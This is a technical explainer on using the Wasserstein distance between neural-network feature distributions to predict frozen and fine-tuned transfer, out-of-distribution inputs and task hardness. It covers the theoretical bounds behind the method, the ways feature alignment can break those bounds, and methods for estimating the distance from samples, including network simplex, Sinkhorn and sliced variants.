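# Wasserstein distance between latent distributions as an indicator of transferability, out-of-distribution data and task hardness

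## What is being measured, and what is it supposed to predict?

The Wasserstein distance measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If each distribution is a pile of earth, the distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it travels. Computer scientists often call it the earth mover's distance. Gaspard Monge posed the underlying problem in 1781, and Leonid Kantorovich gave it its modern form in 1942.

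Machine learning researchers use the Wasserstein distance to compare datasets. A trained neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, so a dataset becomes a cloud of points. Measuring the distance between two clouds usually takes far less computation than training a model, so researchers hope to use it instead of running a training experiment. A small distance would suggest that a model trained on the first dataset will also work on the second. A large distance would suggest that incoming data no longer resemble the training data, or that a new task will be hard to learn.

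### From one image to a latent distribution

An image classifier names the object in a photograph. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels enters the network as 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. The encoder, which is most of the network, turns these into a much shorter list called the feature vector. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, this list has 2,048 entries. The classifier head turns the feature vector into one probability per class, and the class with the highest probability is the prediction. Mehra, Zhang and Hamm (2024), in *Test-time Assessment of a Model's Performance on Unseen Domains via Optimal Transport*, write the encoder as g and the head as h, and count every layer before the final fully connected one as part of g. The composite h(g(x)) is the hypothesis, the function the model has learned from data. The source is the distribution it was learned on, and the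 target is the distribution on which someone now wants to use it.

Running the encoder over a dataset of n images, without using their labels, gives n feature vectors. These vectors, each with weight 1/n, form the dataset's latent distribution, called "latent" because the features are inside the network and appear in neither its input nor its output. Mapping a distribution through a function in this way is called a push-forward. For a finite dataset, as the textbook *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) explains, it moves each point x to g(x) without changing its weight. The latent distribution depends on the encoder as well as the dataset, because a different encoder would map the same images to different points.

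### The distance itself

Suppose the source cloud has points x₁, …, xₙ with weights a₁, …, aₙ, and the target cloud has points y₁, …, yₘ with weights b₁, …, bₘ. Each set of weights adds up to 1. A coupling is a plan for moving the first cloud onto the second: a table of non-negative numbers Pᵢⱼ, each giving the mass that travels from xᵢ to yⱼ. Row i must add up to aᵢ, so that all the mass at xᵢ leaves, and column j must add up to bⱼ, so that yⱼ receives exactly what it needs. Many tables satisfy these conditions. With d(x, y) for the distance between two points, usually the ordinary straight-line one, the two versions of the Wasserstein distance are

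W1 = the minimum, over all couplings, of Σ Pᵢⱼ d(xᵢ, yⱼ)

W2 = the square root of the minimum, over all couplings, of Σ Pᵢⱼ d(xᵢ, yⱼ)²

Monge's version of the problem sends each point to a single destination. Kantorovich's version lets a point split its mass among several destinations, which makes it possible to compare a cloud of 10,000 training images with a cloud of 300 new ones. If both clouds have the same number of equally weighted points, at least one optimal plan is a one-to-one matching.

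For example, suppose the source is {0, 1, 3} and the target is {1, 2, 5} on the number line, with weight 1/3 on each point. Matching the points in sorted order sends 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and 3 to 5. The gaps are 1, 1 and 2, so W1 = (1 + 1 + 2)/3 = 4/3. W2 is the square root of the mean squared gap, so W2 = √((1 + 1 + 4)/3) = √2, or about 1.41.

Sending 0 to 5, 1 to 1 and 3 to 2 moves the points an average distance of 2, which is worse than the sorted plan's 4/3. Sending 0 to 2, 1 to 1 and 3 to 5 also gives an average of 4/3, so the optimal plan for W1 need not be unique. W2 does distinguish these two plans, because squaring the distances penalises a few long moves more than many short ones of the same total length. The average squared distance is 8/3 for this plan and 2 for the sorted plan.

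The squared W2 is the sum of a location term and a shape term. The location term is the squared distance between the two means, and the shape term is the squared W2 between the two clouds after each is centred on zero. In the example, the means are 4/3 and 8/3, so the location term is 16/9. The shape term is the remaining 2/9, because the target is slightly more spread out. Two datasets can therefore have the same average feature vector and still be a positive distance apart.

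For points on a line, sorting always gives an optimal transport plan. The computation grows like n log n for n points, against n³ log n for a general transport problem, according to *Differentiable Ranks and Sorting using Optimal Transport* (2019). Vectors with 2,048 entries have no sorted order, so the distance between sets of them must be computed by optimisation or approximated.

Both W1 and W2 are distances in the strict sense. They are zero only when the two distributions are identical, they obey the triangle inequality, and they are symmetric. Symmetry is slightly awkward for predicting transfer, because transfer has a direction. A model trained on a varied dataset may do well on a narrow one, while a model trained on the narrow dataset fails on the varied one. For a fixed encoder, the distance is the same in both directions.

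### Why this distance, and why on features

Two older measures are total variation, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event, and Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of their densities. Both depend on how the distributions overlap. In the example above, the two sets share only the value 1, so total variation is 2/3, and Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite because the source has mass at 0 where the target has none. If the target's largest point moves from 5 to 500, neither measure changes, while W1 rises from 4/3 to about 166.

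*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) gives the classic version of this argument, using two parallel vertical line segments a horizontal distance θ apart. For any θ other than zero, total variation is 1 and Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite, however close the lines are. W1 equals θ, so it shrinks smoothly to zero as the lines meet. Similarly, feature vectors from two different sets of photographs will practically never coincide, so total variation between the raw clouds is 1 whether photographs of animals are compared with photographs of the same animals in a different light or with chest X-rays. One can fit a smooth density to each cloud and compare the densities instead, but the result then depends on the choice of density.

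The Wasserstein distance has no upper bound and no natural unit. Multiplying every feature by ten makes the distance ten times larger, although a head rescaled to match would make exactly the same predictions. Raw values from two different encoders are therefore not directly comparable.

The Wasserstein distance also inherits the faults of the point-to-point distance it uses, which is the main reason not to compute it on pixels. Shifting a photograph a few pixels to the left changes many of its pixel values but not the object in it. A good encoder has learned to ignore such differences. A second reason applies only when the model will stay fixed. Its prediction depends on the image only through the feature vector g(x), so a change in the image that leaves g(x) the same cannot change the prediction.

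The latent distance can also miss a real difference between datasets. If the encoder discards colour and the target differs from the source only in colour, the distance is zero. That is correct as a prediction of how the model's accuracy will change, provided that the correct labels have not changed too, but it fails to show that the incoming data are unusual. Measuring the distance on features also does not guarantee that it will predict how hard further training will be. *An Information-Geometric Distance on the Space of Tasks* (2020) compared Wasserstein distances on pixels and on features with the measured difficulty of fine-tuning from one image task to another. Neither distance matched the difficulty. The images in the different tasks looked much alike, and the difficulty came from something other than their appearance.

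### Five things to predict

"Will it transfer?" can mean several things, and the literature is not always careful about which.

In frozen transfer, the model is used on the target without further training. The quantity of interest is the accuracy of h(g(x)) on the target, which Mehra and colleagues call transferability. They assume that the source and target share the same classes and that no target labels are available for computing the distance.

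Accuracy after fine-tuning is the model's accuracy after further training on labelled target examples. The target may have entirely new classes, in which case a new head replaces the old one.

Fine-tuning gain is the part of the fine-tuned model's accuracy that comes from pretraining on the source. It is measured against the same network trained on the target from random weights. *k-NN as a Simple and Effective Estimator of Transferability* (Sorkhei, Matsoukas and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the pretrained network's accuracy minus the randomly initialised network's, divided by the pretrained network's. If pretraining lifts accuracy from 60% to 90%, the gain is 1/3. If it lifts accuracy from 97% to 98% on an easy task, the gain is only about 0.01, even though the final accuracy is higher. *Newer is not always better* (2021) also argues against ranking target tasks by raw accuracy when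 they have different numbers of classes, since a ten-class task will tend to score below a five-class one for reasons unrelated to the source.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) status is a yes-or-no label for whether an input, or a batch of inputs, came from a distribution other than the training one. A batch is a small cloud, so the definition above applies to it. A single input is a cloud of one point, so only one coupling exists and W1 reduces to the average distance from that point to the source points. For the source {0, 1, 3} and a new input at 4, W1 is (4 + 3 + 1)/3 = 8/3.

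Task hardness is how poorly a learner can be expected to perform on a task. It can be absolute, as when a task has hundreds of similar classes or noisy labels, or relative to the source tasks available to the learner. A distance between source and target is a natural candidate for measuring only relative hardness, because it does not take into account how hard the target's own classes are to separate.

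### How researchers score the indicator

The usual test for accuracy and gain is to compute the distance for many source-target pairs, measure the actual outcome for each, and correlate the two. If the distance is a good predictor, accuracy falls as the distance grows, so the correlation is negative. Mehra and colleagues report Pearson correlations, which measure how close the relation is to a straight line, so values near -1 are good in their results. Other researchers flip the sign of the distance first, which makes positive values good, so the meaning of the sign in a table depends on which convention it uses.

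Sorkhei and colleagues use weighted Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from -1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. Ordinary Kendall's tau is the share of item pairs that the two rankings order alike minus the share they order differently. *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (Vigna, 2014) defines the weighted version, which gives more weight to pairs near the top. This suits anyone choosing a model, who cares about the top of the list. A pair's weight is the sum of 1/(r + 1) over its two items, where r is an item's rank counted from zero. With three items, swapping the best two lowers the weighted tau to 0.18, while swapping the worst two lowers it to 0.55. Ordinary tau is 0.33 in both cases.

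The standard measure for OOD detection is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector scores a random OOD input higher than a random in-distribution one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. A distance can be used as the score here without changing its sign, since a larger distance should mean that the input is further out of distribution.

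### Success on one, failure on another

Sorkhei and colleagues pretrained networks on four source datasets, including ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. They fine-tuned each network on 12 targets, which ranged from dog breeds to aerial and medical images. To compute the Wasserstein distance, they represented each class by its average feature vector, weighted by the number of images in the class. With signs flipped so that a positive value means smaller distances go with better results, the distance's weighted tau averaged 0.59 against the relative gain and -0.31 against final accuracy, so more distant targets tended to reach higher accuracy.

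A distant task can be easy if it has a few clearly different classes, and a nearby one can be hard if it has hundreds of similar bird species. The same experiments included a deliberately trivial predictor, the inverse of the number of classes. It scored 0.55 for final accuracy and -0.63 for gain, nearly the reverse of the distance's scores. Final accuracy seems to have depended heavily on how hard the target task was, which a distance between feature clouds does not measure.

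Similarly, OOD inputs are not always the ones a model gets wrong. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen methods of estimating a model's uncertainty and found that some of the best on one task were among the worst on another. Part of the reason is that the best possible OOD score for an input is its probability density under the OOD distribution divided by its density under the training distribution, and neither density involves labels or prediction errors. For example, a model can correctly classify a batch of slightly overexposed photographs that are plainly OOD, yet may misclassify an ambiguous photograph from the training distribution.

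Even when the predicted quantity is fixed, a single correlation is weak evidence for an indicator. In *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?*, Agostinelli, Pándy and colleagues (2022) built 715,000 variations of the experimental set-up for comparing such indicators and found that even small variations could change which of two indicators performed better.

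## Why should a small distance mean that a hypothesis transfers?

A correlation shows that the distance worked on the datasets tested. The reason to expect it to work on others is a theorem about averages. A model's risk on a dataset is its average loss, where the loss is the penalty for one answer. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions limits how much the average of a smooth function can differ between them, so if the loss is smooth, it also limits the difference in risk. In their survey of transferability measures, *Understanding Knowledge Transferability for Transfer Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) credit this kind of analysis with justifying the use of a source-target distance as a stand-in for transferability.

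The argument covers only frozen transfer, because it compares a single hypothesis across two distributions. Retraining the head on target labels changes the hypothesis, so the bounds below no longer apply, and a more distant source can then be more useful than a closer one.

### From a distance to a difference in averages

A function is Lipschitz with constant K if moving the input by some distance never changes the output by more than K times that distance. The Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality theorem uses such functions to give a second formula for W1:

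W1(P, Q) = the maximum, over all functions f with Lipschitz constant at most 1, of (average of f under P − average of f under Q)

One half of the theorem is easy to prove. For any coupling P and any such f, moving mass from xᵢ to yⱼ changes f by at most d(xᵢ, yⱼ), so the two averages differ by at most Σ Pᵢⱼ d(xᵢ, yⱼ). The minimum of this sum over all couplings is W1, so the averages differ by at most W1. The other half, that some f always attains this bound, is harder to prove. For the clouds {0, 1, 3} and {1, 2, 5}, f(x) = x attains it, up to a sign, because its averages, 4/3 and 8/3, differ by exactly W1 = 4/3.

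To apply this to a classifier, treat each example as a pair (z, y), with z its feature vector and y its correct label. The distance between two pairs is the distance between their feature vectors, plus 1 if their labels differ. The joint distance is W1 computed with this cost, and the marginal distance is W1 on the features alone. Suppose that the loss is K-Lipschitz in features and labels together, so that two examples at distance D never have losses more than K·D apart. The rows of a coupling add up to the source weights and its columns to the target weights, so the difference between the two risks is an average of differences between individual losses:

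target risk − source risk = Σ Pᵢⱼ (loss on target example j − loss on source example i)

≤ Σ Pᵢⱼ · K · (distance between i and j)

= K × joint W1, if P is an optimal coupling

Swapping source and target gives the same limit in the other direction. With K = 0.5, a joint distance of 0.2 and a source risk of 0.15, the target risk must lie between 0.05 and 0.25.

The error of a classifier that always answers with its most probable class fails the condition. It is 0 or 1 on each example and jumps at the decision boundary, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant K. *Class-based Subset Selection for Transfer Learning under Extreme Label Shift* (Goyal and Edwards, 2025) avoids this problem by using a classifier that answers at random according to its own probabilities. If it gives "cat" a probability of 0.7, it answers "cat" 70% of the time. Its expected error changes smoothly with the features, and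 the paper bounds the difference between its source and target errors by the joint Wasserstein distance times the larger of 1 and the Lipschitz constant of the probabilities. People usually report accuracy for the most probable class, so the bound applies to a closely related quantity, not to the reported accuracy itself.

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is not smooth in the label, because changing the label can increase a very confident head's loss by an arbitrarily large amount. *Understanding the Transferability of Representations via Task-Relatedness* (Mehra, Zhang and Hamm, 2023) puts an infinite transport cost on any move that changes a label. The coupling then matches only examples of the same class, so the loss only needs to be smooth in the features. This requires the two distributions to have the same class proportions.

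### The bound without target labels

Computing the joint distance requires target labels, and anyone with enough of them can measure the accuracy directly. The bound behind most uses of the indicator therefore contains the marginal distance and an extra term that takes the place of the missing labels.

Shen, Qu and colleagues (2017), in *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation*, prove it for two classes and hypotheses h that output a number between 0 and 1. S(h) is the average gap between the output of h and the correct label on the source, and T(h) is the same gap on the target. S(h, h′) and T(h, h′) are the average gaps between the outputs of two hypotheses on the source and target. The hypothesis h* has the smallest possible sum of source and target errors, and λ = S(h*) + T(h*) is that sum.

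If h and h* are both K-Lipschitz, the gap between them is 2K-Lipschitz, since each of the two outputs can change by K times the distance moved. By duality, the average gap on the target exceeds the average gap on the source by at most 2K times W1. The rest is the triangle inequality, once on each domain:

T(h) ≤ T(h*) + T(h, h*)

≤ T(h*) + S(h, h*) + 2K·W1

≤ T(h*) + S(h*) + S(h) + 2K·W1

= S(h) + 2K·W1 + λ

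Shen and colleagues assume that the same labelling rule holds on both domains, but their proof never uses this assumption. The bound still holds when the rules differ, and λ accounts for the difference.

The year before, *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation with Optimal Transport* (Redko, Habrard and Sebban, 2016) proved a similar bound with W1 in place of 2K·W1. It restricts the hypotheses to a ball of smooth functions built from a kernel, which is a similarity function between inputs, and it also measures distance with a kernel. The restriction on the functions and the choice of distance absorb the factor 2K.

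Redko and colleagues also argue that their bound is tighter than older ones based on total variation, because W1 is at most the diameter of the space times the total variation. This holds for small shifts, as in the example of the two parallel lines, but their bound can be looser for large shifts. For example, if the term 2K·W1 is 30, the bound is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

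λ is the awkward term. Computing it takes target labels, which are just what is missing. It also depends on the encoder and on which hypotheses count as candidates. When source and target have no classes in common, a head that outputs only source classes is wrong on every target example, so λ is at least 1 and the bound is useless, as Goyal and Edwards point out.

The formula also suggests when W1 should rank targets or models correctly. When one model is used on many targets, S(h) and K are fixed, so the bound varies only with W1 and λ. If λ is small throughout or grows with W1, ranking the targets by W1 also ranks their bounds correctly, although the actual risks can lie anywhere below the bounds. When many models are compared on one target, S(h), K, W1 and λ all vary, so there is much less reason to trust W1 alone.

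### What the features leave out

The joint distance is never smaller than the marginal one, because any plan for moving labelled examples is also a plan for moving their features. In the other direction, take the cheapest plan for the features and then correct the labels. Two things can make a label wrong on arrival. The source and target may attach different labels to the same feature vector, or the labelling rule may be the same while the move carries an example into the territory of another class. This gives

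joint W1 ≤ (1 + L) × marginal W1 + conditional disagreement

where L measures how fast the source's label probabilities change as the features change. The conditional disagreement is the distance between the label probabilities under the source rule and under the target rule at the same feature vector, averaged over the target.

Goyal and Edwards state this split without L, which makes it false when labels change abruptly. Suppose both domains follow the rule "label 1 if the feature is positive", with every source example at −0.01 and every target example at +0.01. The marginal distance is 0.02 and the rules agree everywhere, but the source and target examples have different labels, so the joint distance is 1.02. Including L matters because classification labels usually change abruptly somewhere. The hope is that a good encoder leaves few examples near those changes.

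*Joint distribution optimal transportation for domain adaptation* (Courty, Habrard and colleagues, 2017) assumes that labels rarely change abruptly between the source and target points that the coupling matches. Specifically, pairs whose labels differ by more than t times their feature distance must have probability at most φ(t). The paper replaces the unknown target labels with the model's own predictions and bounds the target error by the sum of four terms: the resulting joint distance, a correction for finite samples, the combined source and target error of the best hypothesis that satisfies the assumption, and a penalty proportional to φ(t). A larger t lowers the penalty but gives feature distance more weight in the joint cost. The combined error is a slightly different form of λ, so using predicted labels does not remove λ from the bound.

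### Four small cases

Suppose half of the source has feature value −1 and label 0, the other half has feature value +1 and label 1, and the target has the same features with the labels swapped. The feature distributions are identical, so W1 = 0, yet a head that is perfect on the source is wrong on every target example. At each point, the errors of any h on the two domains add up to 1, so S(h) + T(h) = 1 for every h, and λ = 1. For the head that is perfect on the source, the bound equals the target error exactly (0 + 0 + 1), but λ contributes all of it. If the target labels had not been swapped, W1 would also be 0 and that head's target error would be 0, so no measurement on the features alone can distinguish the two cases. The joint distance is 0 without the swap and 1 with it, because changing each point's label in place adds 1 to the distance, while moving each label to the other feature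 value would add 2.

The distance can also be large when the risk does not change. If every feature vector gains a second coordinate to which the head gives zero weight, and the target is shifted by 100 along it, W1 is 100 but the predictions stay the same. The risk also stays the same if the correct labels do not change. W1 is this large because the duality formula takes a maximum over all smooth functions, and the second coordinate attains that maximum even though it has nothing to do with the loss. A linear head for ten classes on ResNet-50's 2,048 features leaves at least 2,038 independent directions in which a shift has no effect on the class scores. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) reviews an older bound whose distance, unlike the Wasserstein distance, counts only the differences that some pair of candidate hypotheses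 can detect.

Rescaling the features causes another problem. If the features grow tenfold and the head's weights shrink to match, W1 grows tenfold but K falls to a tenth, so the product K·W1 in the bound stays the same. Dividing each model's distances by a typical feature length would correct for this, but not for uneven stretching. Suppose target A is the source shifted by 3 along the first axis, and target B is the source shifted by 1 along the second, so B is nearer. If we stretch the second axis by 10 and adjust the head to undo the stretch, A is still at distance 3 but B is now at distance 10, and the predictions are unchanged. Mehra and colleagues prove more generally that any invertible linear change of the features, with a matching change of the head, adds no loss. Even within one model, the ranking of targets by distance therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

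If an attacker moves every feature vector by at most ε, W1 rises by at most ε, because sending each point to its moved copy is a transport plan with an average distance of at most ε. The loss can rise by as much as Kε, which is large when K is large. For example, take features at −0.01 and +0.01 with labels 0 and 1, and the head h(z) = 0.5 + 50z, which predicts both labels perfectly and has K = 50. If the attacker swaps the two points, each moves by 0.02 and both predictions become wrong. The marginal distance is 0 because the feature distribution hasn't changed. The joint distance is only 0.02, but multiplying it by K gives 1, the largest possible error here. A monitor that raises an alarm only when the distance exceeds 0.02 would therefore miss this failure.

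In practice, the size of K depends on where in the network one measures the distance. Shen and colleagues argue that K will not be too large, because training usually penalises large weights. That is optimistic for a whole network, since twenty layers that can each double a distance allow a K of about a million. Measuring on the final features helps a great deal, because then only the head counts. For a linear head with cross-entropy loss and a fixed label, K is at most √2 times the largest factor by which the weight matrix can stretch a vector, which anyone with the weights can compute.

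Training can also lower K. Mehra and colleagues add a penalty when the loss changes too steeply with the features, and note that this restricts the available hypotheses. In the attack example, setting K = 1 rules out every accurate hypothesis. The outputs at −0.01 and +0.01 can then differ by at most 0.02, so the average error on the source is at least 0.49, and λ would be 0.98 even with no shift. A small K gives a meaningful guarantee only if the encoder already separates the classes widely.

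### Sufficient, but necessary only on a further assumption

Under the conditions of the bounds, a small distance implies a small increase in risk, but the ignored coordinate shows that the converse need not hold. *Graph Transfer Learning via Shared Latent Geometry* (Wu, Campbell and Scaglione, 2026) works out both directions for models transferred between networks of different size and layout. Its test problem is to estimate the electrical state of a power distribution network from the readings of a few meters. One encoder turns these readings into a latent vector, and a decoder turns the vector into an estimate for the whole network. During training only, a second encoder receives the full state from a simulator and serves as a teacher.

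Their sufficient condition has four parts. The decoder must have a risk of at most *e* on the new network's task when its inputs follow the teacher's latent distribution. On the reference networks, the two encoders must produce latent distributions at most a W2 distance *a* apart. The new network's latent distribution must be within a W2 distance *b* of the one from training. The loss must be *K*-Lipschitz in the latent vector. The risk on the new network is then at most *e* + *K*(*a* + *b*). The proof uses the triangle inequality, via the training distribution, to bound the distance between the new network's latent distribution and the teacher's by *a* + *b*.

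Only b has to be recomputed for each new network, and it needs no labels. But the unknown labels have moved into e, so the result is not as much stronger than the earlier bounds as it looks. Wu and colleagues treat e as something to verify during training, although it depends on the correct answers for a network that nobody has seen yet. This is safe if the same latent vector has the same correct answer in every network. Physics gives some reason to believe that for power grids, but there would be less reason to believe it for photographs from two hospitals with different diagnostic habits.

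The converse, that successful transfer implies a small distance, requires identifiability. This is the assumption that moving the latent distribution a distance u away from the reference always raises the risk by at least ψ(u), where ψ is a non-decreasing function that starts at zero. If transfer then succeeds with an excess risk of at most δ, the distance cannot exceed the largest u for which ψ(u) is at most δ. In the example with the ignored coordinate, the only ψ that fits is zero everywhere, so the limit on the distance is infinite. Wu and colleagues remark that a decoder can collapse large latent differences into nearly identical risks. A large distance is therefore a reason to check a model, but it doesn't prove that the model has failed.

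Of 100 unseen networks, 95% passed the certificate. The paper acknowledges that K is hard to estimate and can make the bound vacuous, so it also reports a simpler measure, the share of test networks on which the measured error stays within a tolerance. Calculating that share requires the true answers, which are available from a simulator but not in most applications.

### Why minimising the distance spoils it

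Because the bound contains W1, an obvious idea is to train the encoder to make W1 small. Shen and colleagues trained a network to classify source examples correctly while reducing W1 between the source and target features. Average target accuracy rose from 77.8% for a model trained on the source alone to 82.4% across 12 pairs of product categories in Amazon reviews, and from 85.4% to 92.7% across 12 pairs of small image datasets. They report results from the best settings in a grid search for each method, which inflates the accuracies somewhat, but the gains are large.

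Training this way can therefore be useful, but afterwards W1 no longer measures what it did before. Zhao and colleagues' simplest example is an encoder that maps every input to the same point. The distance between any two datasets is then zero, but the features are worthless. Since the source error could reveal this problem, they also construct a second example in which it does not.

In that example, the source is uniform on the interval from −1 to 0, with label 0 in the left half and label 1 in the right half. The target is uniform on the interval from 1 to 2, with label 1 in the left half and label 0 in the right half. A classifier that answers 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 is perfect on both, so λ = 0, while the distance W1 is 2. Suppose the encoder adds 1 to every source point and subtracts 1 from every target point. Both distributions become uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and W1 falls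 to 0. But the right half now has label 1 in the source and label 0 in the target, and the left half has the reverse. Every classifier's two errors therefore add up to 1, so λ rises to 1 and any improvement on the source makes the target worse. Before the alignment, a threshold at −1/2 was perfect on the source and wrong on half of the target, whereas now any classifier that is perfect on the source is wrong on the whole target.

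The encoder has in effect created the swapped-label case. Redko and colleagues had already warned that minimising W1 alone can send a positive and a negative source example to the same target point, or positive examples onto negative ones. They recommend a penalty that discourages sending source examples of different classes to the same place.

Perfect alignment also prevents low error on both domains when their class proportions differ, and Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound on the combined error. Suppose half of the source examples belong to class 1, but 90% of the target examples do. If the two feature distributions are identical, the classifier must predict class 1 equally often on both. Its error rate on each domain is at least the gap between the predicted and true shares of class 1. These two gaps add up to at least 40 percentage points, so the two error rates add up to at least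 0.4. Features with a larger W1 between the domains could allow a lower combined error.

*Rethinking Cross-Modal Fine-Tuning* (Tran, Dao and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that this happens in practice. It studies pretrained models adapted to a new kind of data, such as an image model adapted to cosmic-ray signals. Its bound has a familiar form, although it applies to models that are trained further rather than to frozen transfer. The terms are the source error, a Wasserstein term for the features, a term for how well the new predictor fits the target, and feature-label distortion. Feature-label distortion measures how uncertain the target label remains once we know the source label for the same features. Aligning the features can increase this distortion.

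Among the existing methods measured on the cosmic-ray data, ORCA, which aligns the features before fine-tuning, cut the Wasserstein term substantially but barely changed the distortion. PARE, which mixes source and target features during fine-tuning, ended with a larger Wasserstein term than ORCA but a smaller distortion. PARE's error (one minus AUROC) was lower, 0.12 against 0.15, so choosing between the two by Wasserstein distance would have selected the worse method.

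Tran and colleagues then trained on the sum of the two terms and reached an error of 0.11. During training, this sum correlated strongly with the prediction error on three other tasks, with coefficients between 0.965 and 0.996. Quantities that both fall during the same training run tend to correlate strongly, so these figures are weaker evidence than they look. The comparison between ORCA and PARE is stronger evidence, although it uses only one dataset.

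These objections don't apply to measuring the distance on an encoder that wasn't trained to reduce it. A small distance then at least reflects the data and the encoder, whereas after such training it may reflect only the training objective.

### Prompts and text detectors

Recent work applies the same reasoning to in-context learning, where a language model learns a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) treats each task as a distribution over input-output pairs, and the pretraining tasks as a sample from a distribution over tasks. When the tasks at inference come from a different distribution, the paper's bound on excess risk gains a term controlled by a "lifted" Wasserstein distance, which uses W1 as the distance between individual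 tasks.

For example, suppose all pretraining tasks are of type A, half of the later tasks are of type B, and the W1 between A and B is 4. Half of the mass must move a distance of 4, so the lifted distance is 2. Since each task includes its outputs, this distance does reflect swapped labels. The theorem covers an idealised transformer that ignores the order of the examples, and the experiments are on learning simple functions, so neither guarantees transfer in a commercial chatbot.

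Liang and Li (2026), in *Steer-to-Detect*, use a language model's internal features to decide whether a person or a model wrote a text. They add a learned vector to the features to separate the two kinds of text, compute a score, and set the threshold so that only a chosen share of human texts in a calibration sample exceeds it. They prove that the false alarm rate on new human texts stays close to that share. With 1,000 calibration texts, it is within 4.4 percentage points with 95% probability. The guarantee assumes the new human texts resemble the calibration texts, and Liang and Li also analyse the effect of a shift between the two.

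Duality limits the false alarm rate after the shift. For any margin m, the rate is at most the share of the original human texts that score above the threshold or within m of it, plus K·W1/m. This is because a text that newly crosses the threshold either started within m of it or had its score move by more than m, and only a limited share of scores can move that far when the average move is small. Two of the earlier difficulties don't arise here. All the texts are human, so no labels can swap and there is no λ. K is also at most 2, because the score is the dot product of the feature vector with a fixed vector, the difference between two vectors of length 1. Even so, a W1 of 0.01 with a margin of 0.1 allows up to 20 percentage points of extra false alarms.

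## How is the distance estimated from samples of latent vectors?

The bounds concern the distance between two distributions, but people have only samples, perhaps 5,000 training images and 300 new ones. The distance between the samples is usually larger than the true distance, and in high dimensions the excess can be larger than the shift one wants to measure.

### From two sets of images to one number

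Mehra and colleagues use a typical procedure. They take the features just before the classifier head, where they insert a layer that shortens the feature vector to 128 numbers.

They then normalise the features, separately for source and target, to make distances from different models comparable. However, subtracting each dataset's own mean sets the location term of W2 to zero, and dividing each coordinate by the dataset's own spread removes part of the shape term. Normalising both datasets with the source mean and spread keeps these differences.

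For m source vectors and n target vectors, the cost matrix C has m rows and n columns. Its entry Cᵢⱼ is the straight-line distance between source vector i and target vector j, or the square of that distance for W2. With 10,000 images in each set, the matrix has 100 million entries and takes up 800 megabytes at eight bytes per entry. With 100,000 in each set, it takes up 80 gigabytes.

The last step is to find the coupling P with the smallest total cost Σ Pᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ. This total and the conditions on the rows and columns are linear in P, so the problem is a linear programme. The network simplex algorithm starts from a valid coupling with few nonzero entries and swaps which entries it uses until no swap lowers the total cost. Some optimal coupling has at most m + n − 1 nonzero entries, so almost all of its mn entries are zero.

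The running time grows like n³ log n, so doubling the sample size makes the calculation take slightly more than eight times as long. *A Network Simplex Framework For Discrete Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (2026) gives a similar rate for advanced versions of the algorithm, but a worst case of order n⁵ for the basic one. This growth matters less for small datasets. Mehra and colleagues needed about two seconds on PACS, which contains 9,991 artworks, cartoons, photographs and sketches of seven kinds of object.

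### Sinkhorn: a blurred plan

For larger samples, the usual shortcut is entropic regularisation, which Cuturi (2013), in *Sinkhorn Distances*, introduced to machine learning. It adds a penalty to the cost:

minimum, over all couplings, of Σ Pᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ + ε Σ Pᵢⱼ log(Pᵢⱼ / (aᵢbⱼ))

The penalty is zero when every source point spreads its mass over all target points in proportion to their weights, and it grows as the plan concentrates that mass on fewer target points. The best plan has the form Pᵢⱼ = uᵢ exp(−Cᵢⱼ/ε) vⱼ. Sinkhorn's algorithm finds u and v by rescaling the rows to sum to the source weights, then the columns to sum to the target weights, and repeating until both sets of sums are correct. Each round takes about n² operations, which a graphics processor can do in parallel.

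Regularisation blurs the plan by spreading mass over more pairs of points, which raises the transport cost. Suppose both clouds consist of the points 0 and 1, equally weighted, so W1 is 0. With ε = 1, the regularised plan leaves only 73% of the mass in place and moves the rest to the other point, giving a transport cost of 0.27. With ε = 0.1, the transport cost is below 0.0001. On images of handwritten digits, Cuturi found that the regularised transport cost stayed about 10% above the exact one even when the penalty was weak.

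*Sample Complexity of Sinkhorn Divergences* (Genevay, Chizat and colleagues, 2018) proves that for small ε the regularised minimum exceeds the exact one by at most about 2εd log(1/ε), where d is the number of dimensions. It also describes a correction, the Sinkhorn divergence, which subtracts half of each cloud's regularised distance to itself so that the distance between identical clouds is zero.

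The right ε depends on the scale of the features, because ε is in the same units as the cost. A fixed value blurs the plan heavily for a model with short feature vectors and hardly at all for one with long vectors. Cuturi therefore set ε to a fraction of the median cost, most often a ninth. If ε is very small, the algorithm needs many more rounds, which brings back the original difficulty.

### Slicing: many easy problems instead of a hard one

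Sorting solves the transport problem on a line. The sliced Wasserstein distance exploits this by projecting both clouds onto many random directions θ, each a vector of length 1:

sliced W2 = the square root of the average, over directions θ, of W2² between the projected clouds

The projection of a feature vector z onto a direction θ is the dot product θ·z. Tran and Schreuder (*Minimax-Optimal Two-Sample Test with Sliced Wasserstein*, 2025) count about LNd operations to project N vectors of length d onto L directions, and LN log N to sort the projected values. No step requires the n-by-n cost matrix.

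Sliced W2 is a different distance from W2 and usually much smaller. If a whole cloud of latent vectors shifts by 3 in some direction, W2 is 3. The average squared dot product of that shift with a random unit vector is 9/d, where d is the number of features, so sliced W2 is 3/√d, or 0.27 for 128 features and 0.07 for 2,048. Sliced distances from encoders with different numbers of features are therefore not directly comparable. A shift along a single direction can also be hard to detect when thousands of other directions are unchanged.

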